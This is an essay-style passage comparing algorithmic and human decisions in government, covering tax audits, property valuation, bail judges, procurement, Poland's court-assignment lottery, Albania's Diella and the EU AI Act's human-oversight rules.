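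The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm first produced a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen group, 39 analysts in the final sample, and asked managers to assign those cases as they saw fit. The other 56 analysts worked from the algorithm's lists. By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44 percent of the cases that managers assigned and 38 percent of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences in analysts and cases, the researchers estimate that automation reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 40 percent. They found no clear effect on fines or appeal outcomes.

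This evidence is fairly weak. Without most of those adjustments, the estimate is 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 simulated reshuffles of the analysts between the two groups, a gap at least as large appeared about 7 percent of the time. Before the work began, the agency cancelled 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's. If the cancelled lists would have gone to slow analysts, this made the managers look better than they were. Managers also had fewer people than usual to find work for, so they may have taken more care.

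The researchers have a plausible explanation for the gap. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case, compared with only 3 points under the algorithm. Complex cases also seem to account for nearly all the lost output. The algorithm reduced timely completion by more than 9 points for complex cases and by less than 1 for simple ones, although this difference is statistically shaky too.

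Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers were using soft information, such as who writes well and who copes with pressure. That may be part of the explanation, but the agency had already labelled each case as complex or simple and kept records of its analysts' experience, so a programmer could have matched cases to analysts on that basis. The agency also ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the 104 analysts then in the plan, so the algorithm was filling lists for people nobody could yet identify. The managers' cases went out in August and September, when the managers could probably see who had joined. Their advantage may have come partly from having newer data.

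A milder use of the same software was more successful. The agency displayed a suggested completion date next to randomly chosen cases. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish these cases on time than those without a date. The effect was concentrated among cases that managers had assigned. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of undated cases on the same list, but the result suggests that managers and scheduling software can work well together.

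Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately in Senegal. The data weren't especially sparse for a country at Senegal's income level. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists tax returns, customs records, treasury payments to firms and third-party reports of sales. But a business that sells for cash to customers who keep no records will hardly show up in any of these, while an inspector walking past can see the queue. The inspector's advantage may shrink as more people pay by phone.

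Officials don't always have more information than the data provides, though. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), a study of how Senegalese officials value property for tax, attributes the gaps in performance to the officials' limited knowledge.

### How much bribery there was to remove

If officials rarely take bribes, taking decisions away from them does harm and has hardly any benefit. Robodebt is the clearest example. The government was looking for overpayments to claimants, not corrupt staff, so there was no fall in bribery to offset the harm.

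Peru's managers could have sold favourable case assignments, since a company facing a fine would like a lenient analyst, just as brokers in Toamasina wanted a friendly inspector. If managers had done this on a large scale, fines should have been lower in their group, and the researchers saw no sign of that. But they had data on only 396 fines, and favours for a handful of companies would not have shown up in the average.

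Gujarat and Senegal are more likely to have had serious corruption. Gujarat's private auditors had falsely passed many polluting factories, though that doesn't prove that the regulator's inspectors were dishonest too. In Senegal, the researchers were worried enough about bribes to plan a survey question on them (Bachas, 2018, *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, a presentation of the design). In both places, however, the reform changed only how targets were chosen. An inspector sent to a factory by lottery can still take a bribe to ignore its pollution, and a tax auditor sent to a shop by an algorithm still goes through the books with the owner. So it isn't surprising that corruption in Senegal didn't fall. These experiments gave up the officials' knowledge of where to look but left the main opportunity for bribes in place, so they are a poor test of rules that replace the whole decision.

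Pakistan's poverty score replaced the whole decision and did better than politicians who knew their neighbours but favoured their own clans. Inspectors in Toamasina presumably also knew a lot about second-hand machinery. Soft information helps the public only if officials have a reason to use it for the public. It can also make a corrupt official more effective at extracting bribes, because he knows how much each importer can afford to pay.

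The Punjab experiment is more reassuring about this risk than the others. Purchasing officers are well placed to take kickbacks from suppliers, and the reform removed a check that was supposed to prevent them. If officers had responded mainly by taking more kickbacks, prices should have gone up. Instead, the government paid 9 percent less, though some officers may have taken kickbacks anyway. Governments can repeat this test wherever they buy standard goods and record the prices.

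Inspections are harder to judge, because nobody knows what the inspector would have found at the places he didn't visit. Choosing a few visits by lottery can help. In the invented example of 100 factories, the regulator finds six gross polluters when it chooses all 20 visits itself. If it leaves two to a random draw, it can expect to find about 5.6. In return, an auditor gets a regular look at factories the officials had decided to skip, and if the same inspector keeps skipping the dirtiest ones, somebody can ask him why.

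## Whether the fault is dishonesty or poor judgment

An inspector who keeps skipping the dirtiest factories may be taking bribes from them, or he may not know which factories are dirty. The pollution is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Assigning a different inspector by lot would break up a corrupt arrangement, but it wouldn't help if the other inspectors are just as badly informed. Heavier penalties for bribery wouldn't correct ignorance either. The choice between rules, lotteries and discretion therefore depends partly on which fault is more common.

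### Waste that benefits nobody in office

*Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) introduced the usual names for the two kinds of loss. Active waste benefits the official who causes it, as when a buyer overpays a supplier in return for a kickback. Passive waste benefits no official and can occur, for example, because the buyer doesn't know the going price or because red tape makes every purchase expensive.

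The three economists compared what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023), which reused the data, describes 6,068 purchases of 21 goods, such as laptops, paper and desks, by 208 bodies. Some bodies paid consistently more than others for equivalent goods. In an earlier version of the study (Prat, Bandiera and Valletti, 2008), central government paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies.

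A high price alone doesn't show whether the buyer was corrupt or careless, but the buyer's response to a lower price can help show which. In 2000 Italy set up a national purchasing agency, Consip, which agreed prices with suppliers and let other public bodies order at those prices. Suppose two offices each pay €130 for a chair that Consip offers at €100. One buyer gets €10 back from the supplier, while the other has never found a better price. The careless buyer has good reason to switch to Consip, but the corrupt one would lose his €10, so he will look for an excuse not to. If most waste is active, meaning that the buyer benefits from it, we would expect the bodies that pay the most to avoid Consip. If most of it is passive, meaning that the buyer gains nothing, we would expect them to be keen to use it.

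The Italian purchases fitted the passive explanation much better. Bandiera and her co-authors estimated that 83 percent of the waste was passive. According to a summary in FREE Policy Briefs, public bodies would have saved 21 percent of their spending if they had all paid what the cheapest tenth paid.

It is risky to read so much into who used Consip, because ministries had to use it from 2000 to 2002, before other bodies had to. Lotti and her co-authors point out that this may be why central government used it more. The bodies with the highest prices may therefore have been following orders. But any office could opt out by declaring that Consip's products didn't meet its needs, so a corrupt buyer had an easy excuse not to use it. The 83 percent also applies only to standard goods, and it would be a mistake to assume the same share for bridges, where a bribe is much easier to hide in the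 price.

Lotti and colleagues found that Consip also lowered prices for public bodies that kept buying on their own, which paid 22 percent less on average after it entered a market. Most of the saving went to less competent buyers and came from complicated goods such as laptops and projectors. Prices stayed down even when Consip had no contract open, so suppliers weren't cutting them only for fear of losing customers to it. The most likely explanation is that buyers had learned what a laptop should cost. But a published price also makes a kickback harder to hide, so some of the saving could have come from reducing active waste. Publishing prices is therefore a cheap first step for a government that doesn't know which fault it has.

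### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on the rent it could fetch in a year. In Dakar, the capital, most rental agreements are informal and owners rarely report sales, so officials have to work out the values themselves.

Knebelmann and colleagues tested an alternative in 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, during the city's first digital property census. In half of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials asked occupants about the rent, as before, and made their own estimate if they got no believable answer. In the other half, they entered 18 features they could see from the street, such as the type of fence. An algorithm combined these with satellite measurements to predict the property's value, and the officials couldn't see the prediction. The researchers also applied a second algorithm to these neighbourhoods, which used only location, floor area and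 number of storeys, none of it supplied by the officials.

They hired licensed assessors to find out who was right, at a daily fee ten times what the government paid its field officials. The comparison covers 2,289 properties.

| | Officials' judgment | Algorithm with officials' inputs | Algorithm without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in yearly value, millions of CFA francs | 8.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
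| Typical tax rate, cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Typical tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The algorithm that used the officials' inputs cut the gap between the official value and the market value by 45 percent, and the one without them cut it by 56 percent. The first algorithm did worse because officials entered some of the features wrongly, even though it had more information and fitted the assessors' own data slightly better. The most problematic feature seems to have been the type of wall cladding, which has six categories that a layman can easily confuse.

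The researchers used assessors' valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge them, which could have biased the comparison. The results held up when they tested the algorithms only on properties that had not been used to build them. Algorithms built from residents' survey answers also did better than officials, but less clearly.

### Ignorance or collusion?

Officials typically valued the most expensive fifth of properties at 23 percent of their market value. Bribery would produce this pattern, since rich owners gain the most from a low valuation and can offer the largest bribes.

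After the census, the researchers showed 166 officials photographs of two properties, one cheap and one expensive, named the neighbourhoods and asked what each would rent for. The officials could not profit from their answers. On average, they put the expensive property at 31 percent of its true value. Their answers implied a typical tax rate of 1.8 percent, almost exactly the rate they had produced in the field.

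Evidence from officials' meetings with owners also suggests poor judgment rather than dishonesty. An owner can hardly bribe an official he never meets, yet officials undervalued expensive properties about as badly when they hadn't met the owner. They valued these properties at 20 percent of market value without a meeting and 31 percent with one. In a survey, only 1 percent of owners said that anyone had asked them for a bribe.

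This is convincing evidence that ignorance was enough to produce the low values, but it doesn't show that every official was honest. A few corrupt valuations would be hard to detect among so many bad ones, and two photographs are a small test. Dakar's officials also had less to offer in exchange for a bribe than many tax officials, because a separate agency sent out the bills and collected the money.

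The researchers also told half the officials that the owner of the photographed property was retired and the other half that he had a job. Officials valued the same property 31 percent lower if they thought the owner was retired. The researchers' survey found that retired owners in Dakar are no poorer than others, but 42 percent of officials disagreed that it was fair to make them pay the tax. No one had bribed these officials, and teaching them villa prices wouldn't have changed their views on taxing pensioners.

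Half the officials saw a fact sheet on property values in the region before they looked at the photographs, and they did no better than the rest. Officials didn't improve with experience either. Dropping the worst officials would have helped, but the government would have had to drop 77 of the 197 just to match the weaker of the two algorithms.

Officials' one advantage over the algorithms was in valuing the cheapest properties. They typically valued the cheapest fifth at 83 percent of market value, while both algorithms overvalued them by nearly a quarter. An algorithm that uses only size and location can't account for one house being shabbier than its neighbours. Officials could see a house's condition and ask a tenant what he paid. They also knew this part of the market, because those who rented their own homes paid rents near the bottom of it. When they had only a photograph, they overvalued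 a cheap property by 90 percent on average, so visiting in person probably helped a lot.

The algorithms were still closer to the market value on average, even for cheap properties. But a government may think it worse to overcharge a poor family than to undercharge one by the same amount. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest sending officials to the cheapest fifth of properties and using the simpler algorithm everywhere else. The government would first have to predict which properties are cheap, and the researchers estimate that it would miss 17 percent of them.

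Differences in staff skill and training data help explain why officials did so badly here when Senegal's tax inspectors beat an algorithm at choosing whom to audit. The inspectors were highly skilled, and the algorithm had no record of true evasion to train on. Dakar's valuers were temporary staff with four days' training, compared with algorithms trained on nearly 5,000 professional valuations.

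### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Judges, like temporary staff, can show poor judgment. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could prevent up to about a quarter of the crime committed by defendants awaiting trial, without jailing more people. Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, later said that judges were releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. He adds that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

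Many judges now see an algorithm's recommendation but can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overruled the algorithm in 12 percent of cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended jail.

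A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one even if she is bad at judging which defendants are risky, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 whom the algorithm rates safest would have done so, the judge released some riskier defendants while detaining safer ones.

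Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges got their cases more or less at random, so each saw a similar mix of people. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly how that whole group behaves. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent.

An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Overall, the judges raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random, though the margin of error is nearly 30 points either way.

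The other 10 percent of judges improved on the algorithm. Better and worse judges overruled it about equally often and made much the same use of the facts it already had, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to race and other demographic facts. The worse judges also reacted more to other defendants' cases. After a hearing in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed.

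The researchers didn't look for bribes, and a judge who took bribes to release defendants would also have a bad record. But bribery wouldn't explain why a stranger's crime makes a judge jail the next defendant.

Letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Skill does seem to last, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. But the average judge had only about 600 cases, too few to identify most of the good ones reliably. Neither experience nor a law degree predicted skill. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that is a weak basis for deciding whom to trust.

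Public pressure doesn't improve judgment much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

Some bad decisions may come from fear of blame rather than bribery or ignorance. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lenient recommendations made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge, perhaps because she can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. A judge who jails someone to protect her own career causes active waste by the usual definition, even if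 she takes no bribe.

### Telling error from corruption

Suppose two customs inspectors each handle 100 shipments worth $100,000 apiece. One values every shipment at $96,000. The other values 90 correctly and the remaining ten, which all belong to the same broker, at $60,000. Each has undervalued the goods by $400,000 in total, so a manager who looks only at totals can't tell the inspectors apart.

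Sorting the errors by client distinguishes the two inspectors. If the second inspector's ten mistakes had fallen on shipments at random, the chance that they would all fall on one broker's ten shipments would be less than one in a trillion. In Madagascar, researchers used a similar idea to find inspectors who were paired with particular brokers too often.

The manager can check the suspicion with a blind test, either by hiding the brokers' names or by sending the suspect broker's goods through again under another name. The first inspector will still say $96,000. If the second now says $100,000, he knew the right value all along. If he still gets it wrong, the test proves less, because he could be both corrupt and ignorant. An inspector who makes his living from false values has little reason to learn how to value goods correctly.

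Repeating cases without changing the name measures noise, but it won't reveal a mistake that every inspector makes. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, as the assessors did in Dakar.

Comparing officials with one another works best when they get their cases at random. In Dakar, the identity of the official explained 34 percent of the variation in valuation errors when officials used their own discretion. This shows that an owner's tax depended heavily on which official valued the property, but not why. An official whose valuations differ from the others' may be corrupt or confused, or he may be the only one who is right.

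| What the checks find | Likely fault | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Errors favour one client and vanish when the name is hidden | Bribery or capture | Random assignment, surprise re-checks, an overseer whom the client doesn't pay |
| Errors lean the same way for every client, even when nobody can gain | Ignorance | Published prices, a rule, better-qualified staff |
| Errors favour a type of person, such as pensioners | Bias | Hiding that fact from the official, or a rule that leaves it out |
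| Like cases get different answers, with no pattern | Noise | A rule, or the average of several independent opinions |

Bribery and capture look the same in these checks, and telling them apart usually takes bank records or a witness. The difference matters most for punishment. Prosecutors can pursue an inspector who took cash, but one who has grown fond of a broker may have broken no law, and moving him to another port may be the only remedy.

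The faults also make each other worse. When Dakar's officials set the values, tax rates differed from the median by 143 percent on average, compared with 46 percent under the simpler algorithm. An official could have taken a bribe to value a property at a third of its true worth without attracting attention, because honest colleagues were producing equally low valuations by mistake. Under the algorithm, a value that low would be much easier to spot. So even a government that cares only about bribery has a good reason to reduce honest error.

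## Whether corruption disappears or moves to those who run the system

An algorithm makes a suspiciously low valuation easy to spot, unless someone has bribed the person who runs the algorithm. Sceptics of automation expect such bribery to happen often. They think taking decisions away from officials mostly shifts corruption to the people who design and run the software.

### The displacement argument

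The argument starts from a study of officials' discretion rather than bribery. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined how the Netherlands administered student grants and traffic fines. Officials at first decided each case themselves. Later they filled in computer forms that guided the decision, and eventually computers settled most cases alone. Bovens and Zouridis argued that the officials' discretion had passed to the people who turned the law into software. For example, if a grant depends on whether a student lives with her parents, a designer has to decide how to treat someone who goes home at weekends, and that choice applies to thousands of students.

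It takes several more steps to get from there to corruption:

1. Software can't remove discretion altogether, because someone still chooses the rule, its settings and its exceptions.
2. Some of those choices are worth a lot to particular people.
3. Those people can find an operator and make a deal with him.
4. Operators are no more honest than the officials they replace, and nobody watches them more closely.

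Designers clearly have discretion, but it is less obvious that they can sell it. A grant would not be worth the trouble of bribing the programmer, because a grant rule treats everyone with the same records alike. A student would have to pay either for a change that also helped thousands of others or for an exception that named her, which any colleague could find in the code.

An importer has much more to gain. A customs risk system can be set to spare one firm's containers a proper inspection, as investigators allege happened in Indonesia. Software that assigns cases may be the easiest to abuse, since it only has to produce a name, and one rigged assignment looks the same as a random one. So we should expect corruption to move to the operators most where they can single out one party with a lot at stake, and less in a programme like Bihar's, which makes many small wage payments. The fall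 in spending there did last for several years.

### A few operators or many clerks

Defenders of automation can accept all this and still prefer operators to clerks, because there are fewer of them to watch. Suppose an anti-corruption agency has the budget for 20 thorough investigations a year. In an office with 400 clerks, each clerk has a 5 percent chance of facing one. If software replaces the clerks and eight people run it, the agency can investigate each operator twice a year and have four investigations left over. It also has less to review, because 400 clerks who each decide 500 cases a year make 200,000 decisions, while the operators might change the software's settings 50 times.

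One objection is that a corrupt operator can rig every case, whereas a dishonest clerk can sell only his own. If declaring a false value saves an importer $12,000 in duty, an operator who lets through 1,000 such shipments a year creates $12 million for the parties to share. If exposure would cost him $200,000 in lost pay and pension, a $1 million bribe is worth taking even if he is certain to be caught. The threat of losing his job therefore won't stop him, though the threat of prison might.

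For operators, the speed of the checks matters more than the number of investigations. If someone independent has to approve each change before it takes effect, a corrupt operator has nothing to sell. If an auditor reviews changes a week later, about 19 shipments have gone through, and the parties have about $230,000 to share, hardly more than the operator stands to lose. If the auditor waits for the annual audit, they have the full $12 million to share.

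The case for watching a few operators also assumes that whoever watches them wants them to be honest. A group of eight is easy to watch, but a minister can also easily fill it with his own appointees. To influence 400 clerks, he would have to pressure many people, any of whom might talk to a journalist. If his ministry runs the software, he may need only one loyal engineer and no bribe. This kind of capture is especially hard to stop because the operator's boss benefits from it.

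### Who draws Poland's judges

Poland's justice minister appoints the heads of the ordinary courts, who used to have a lot of influence over which judge heard a case. In 2017, under the Law and Justice party (PiS), a new law required courts to allocate cases by random draw instead. Since 2018, courts have run the draw with a program known by its Polish initials, SLPS. According to Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases*, people saw the draw as a way to counter the power of court heads and, through them, of the ministry.

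But the ministry also controls the draw, since it developed the program and the minister sets the rules for it by regulation. According to the Eticas Foundation, which campaigns for accountable algorithms, the ministry published documents explaining how SLPS works but turned down a request for the source code from two civil society groups in 2017. The ministry promised a system "blind like Themis", the Greek goddess of justice. Eticas cites qualitative evidence that the matching wasn't random, but it knew of no quantitative study. That is a weak basis for an accusation, though outsiders can't get much better evidence without the code or complete records of the draws.

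When PiS lost power in 2023, its opponents took over the program. SLPS had been drawing all three judges on three-judge panels. On 29 September 2025 the new justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, issued a regulation under which it would draw only the rapporteur, who leads the case. The head of the court division would pick the other two under a procedure set by the court's president.

300polityka's *Żurek* (2025) gives the minister's reasons. He said that, according to IT specialists, one person in the ministry could determine who got which case, and that judges therefore called the program the "ziobrolotek", a lottery named after the former PiS justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro. He also complained that the draws put the same judge on several panels, so she had to run between hearings and cases took longer.

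The reform fits the complaint about delays much better than the complaint about rigging. It lets the head of a division choose two judges, but this doesn't prevent anyone from rigging the draw for the third. If one person in the ministry could steer the draw, that person now worked for Żurek, who could have published the code or given the program to someone else to run.

Ziobro accused the government of taking random assignment away from Poles so it could decide verdicts. The Association of Polish Judges, which Brussels Signal describes as a group of PiS allies, said most judges in each case would now be allies of a court head appointed by the minister. Żurek had given them some reason to worry by replacing 25 court heads on 15 September, two weeks before the regulation, despite protests from the courts.

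Suppose a division has 12 judges, three of whom would do the minister a favour. If a fair draw fills all three seats on a panel, those judges have a majority on about 13 percent of panels. If the head of the division chooses the judges for two of the seats, he can give them a majority every time. But someone who rigs the draw can do the same, and the critics could not show that the old draw was fair. Each side accused the ministry of being able to choose judges, either through its software or through the court heads it appoints. Neither Żurek in his video nor the critics in their statements named a case in which anyone had manipulated the choice of judges.

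### A ruling from a disputed court

Poland's president and the National Council of the Judiciary, a body that helps select judges, challenged the regulation. On 12 November 2025 the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down most of the challenged provisions. According to the Tribunal's *The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation*, the law of 2017 requires a draw, so a minister can't use a regulation to replace it with someone's choice. The law also allows a change of panel only when the existing one can't continue or faces a lasting obstacle, and the regulation gave court presidents more freedom than that. Finally, Żurek had to consult the National Council, but he made considerable changes after consulting it on a draft from August.

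The argument about the draw looks strong regardless of who made it. If drawing whole panels causes delays, the government can ask parliament to change the law. But that would have been difficult, because the president who had challenged the regulation could have vetoed the change.

The Polish government doesn't recognise the Tribunal, and five weeks later, on 18 December, the Court of Justice of the European Union supported its position. The court held that the Tribunal is not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of irregularities in the appointment of three members in 2015 and of its president in 2016. The case was about two 2021 rulings in which the Tribunal had rejected EU decisions on judicial independence, and did not involve the draw. The government had already accepted all the complaints against the Tribunal. None of the three judges who ruled on Żurek's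 regulation was among the four people whose appointments were irregular, but the finding covers the Tribunal as a whole.

Jaraczewski and Pech go further in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), questioning whether the EU court should have taken such a body's output seriously at all. In September 2026 the Tribunal ruled that the EU court has no right to assess the appointment of Polish judges, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TK uderza w TSUE. Europejski Trybunał nie może oceniać statusu polskich sędziów* (2026). So a litigant who doubts that his panel is lawful can point to a ruling against the regulation, but it comes from a body that the EU's highest court doesn't accept as a proper court.

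### A fair draw after an unexplained removal

A separate case, known by the invented name Rowicz, concerned the software itself. It arose from two appeals over late payments, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*. The college of the regional court in Warsaw, an administrative body, released a judge from cases she had already been assigned, and SLPS drew a replacement. In February 2025 the regional court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether a panel formed this way was still an independent tribunal. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025) lists the regional court's concerns: a minister had developed the generator, nobody could inspect the code, the draw didn't guarantee even workloads, and the judge had no effective way to challenge the college's decision.

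The Warsaw court also considered the removal of the first judge arbitrary. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* comments that a draw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity", because the result looks like chance. If a court has ten judges and someone wants a particular one, a single fair draw gives him a 10 percent chance. If he can have the drawn judge removed and the case drawn again, up to four times, his chance rises to 50 percent. Each draw is fair, so even a perfect inspection of the software would find nothing wrong.

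Advocate General Dean Spielmann advised the EU court on the case in an opinion of 19 March 2026. He did not object in principle to a random number generator that works without human intervention, as long as there are safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference. But he objected to laws that let a college take cases away from a judge without setting criteria or requiring reasons, even if the judge agrees. He thought the judge didn't need her own right to sue, provided a court could review the reassignment as part of the case. EU Law Radar notes that he didn't directly answer the question about the secret code.

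The EU court ruled on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the court accepted the new panel as an independent and impartial tribunal, even if the judge can't challenge the reassignment. The judge had been released at her own request, which makes her removal look much less sinister than the Warsaw court had suggested.

The judgment also called for SLPS to operate on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people. Such rules would help, but a ministry could publish them and still keep the code secret. And the person Żurek warned about, who could supposedly choose judges from inside the ministry, may well have been authorised to run the program.

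### Albania's AI minister

Diella is much more famous than SLPS but has probably decided far less. It began as a chatbot in January 2025, and in September Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister, tasked with ridding public tenders of corruption. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it. AKSHI also runs e-Albania, the website Albanians use to deal with the state, and buys a lot of technology.

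In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, and both were placed under house arrest. The group allegedly used intimidation and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints so that companies chosen in advance could win, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors also suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death over his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

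The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Some of AKSHI's contracts went through procedures classified as state secrets, so the public couldn't follow them. Police arrested the two businessmen accused of leading the group in July and August 2026. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. IntelliNews reported in mid-August that prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not yet indicted anyone.

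If the charges are true, they support the least certain step in the displacement argument, that operators are no more honest than the officials they replace. The case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, because its development was not among the suspect tenders.

There may not have been much to tamper with, since nothing the government has published shows Diella choosing the winner of a tender. Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and the government has promised that its decisions will be auditable. But IntelliNews found that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of "next year", which probably means 2027.

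If Diella does start evaluating bids, AKSHI shouldn't run it, because the agency would then be hosting the software that judges its own tenders. A corrupt manager there could sell both the contract and the evaluation. Even if nobody tampered with Diella, it would miss much of what prosecutors describe. Software that scores bids can pick the best bid it receives, but it can't detect that a rival dropped out because somebody threatened him.

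### Making operators easier to check

Each way of cheating calls for a different safeguard.

| How an operator can cheat | What makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Run a different program from the official one | Publish the code, so that outsiders can rerun it on the same data and compare results |
| Change a setting to help one firm | Log who asked for each change, and have someone outside the agency approve it first |
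| Keep a case out of the draw | Let an outsider compare the list of all cases with the list of drawn ones |
| Remove the chosen judge and draw again | Require written reasons, and publish every redraw |
| Favour the same people repeatedly | Give researchers the full records, so that they can test for patterns |

Agencies often say that publishing code would help people cheat. This is a reasonable worry for a program that selects tax returns for audit, and it is better to let an independent auditor read that code in confidence. The worry doesn't justify keeping a lottery's code secret, because a good lottery stays unpredictable even when everyone knows how it works. If SLPS evens out workloads in a way that lets lawyers guess the next judge, that is a reason to change the program rather than keep it secret.

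Publishing the code of a system like Diella would be less useful if its decisions depended on a model learned from data, since nobody can read such a model like a list of rules. An auditor would have to test it, for instance by submitting the same bid under two firms' names and comparing the scores.

Logs are useful only if the operator can't edit them, so someone else should receive a copy as each entry is made. The log should also record overrides by senior people. In Indonesia, the alleged changes to the risk system came from enforcement officials, so a log that recorded only the technician who loaded the new settings would have pointed to the wrong person.

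Handing the software to a separate operator is difficult. Madagascar's customs service gave its draw to an outside firm, but the service's own IT staff kept some shipments out of the draw. Chinese cities won over the firm that ran their pollution monitors by giving it other contracts. In Poland, the National Council of the Judiciary could run SLPS, but Żurek doesn't trust the present council. He wants to disband it and have judges, not parliament, elect a new one, which PiS would probably not trust.

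Outside statistical checks, like the one that exposed the rigged draw in Madagascar, can reveal repeated rigging. But a minister who cares about a single trial needs to rig only one draw. In a court with ten judges, the judge he wanted would have had a 10 percent chance of getting the case in a fair draw, so no statistical test can show that he cheated.

A single trial is protected only if outsiders can check the draw as it happens. Two camps that distrust each other can do this without finding a neutral operator. Suppose there are ten judges, numbered from 0 to 9. The government and the opposition each seal a digit in an envelope, and both hand over their envelopes before either is opened. The last digit of the sum is the number of the judge who gets the case. If the government wrote 7 and the opposition wrote 6, the sum is 13 and judge 3 gets the case. As long as one side picks its digit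 at random and keeps it secret, every judge has the same chance, whatever the other side does. With longer numbers and a published formula, one pair of envelopes could assign judges to a whole day's cases.

The two camps would not need to trust the ministry's software, but they would still have to agree on which ten judges belong on the list. That would be difficult in Poland, where Żurek regards judges appointed under the previous president as illegitimate, according to Brussels Signal, and has promised to remove or demote them.

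## How the people who oversee AI err and can be captured

Poland's rival camps disagree about who should choose an overseer. The European Union's AI Act mostly concerns what overseers must be able to do once chosen. Its main rule on this, Article 14, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide asylum claims.

### What the law asks of overseers

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate, the design should enable overseers to:

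- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of their own automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that only the supplier has a duty to make overseers aware of the bias, although the overseers work for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation has to appoint competent people, but an on-screen warning won't help much if a bank gives its overseers thirty seconds per loan application. The supplier's duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine usually requires knowing the right answer.

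Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a lot of harm, if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

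A second reviewer reduces honest error less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches, and each reviewer wrongly accepts 200 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about 40. But if 100 of the false matches look so close that both reviewers accept them, and their other mistakes are unrelated, the pair will let through about 111, even though each reviewer still wrongly accepts 200.

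None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

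### Green's two objections

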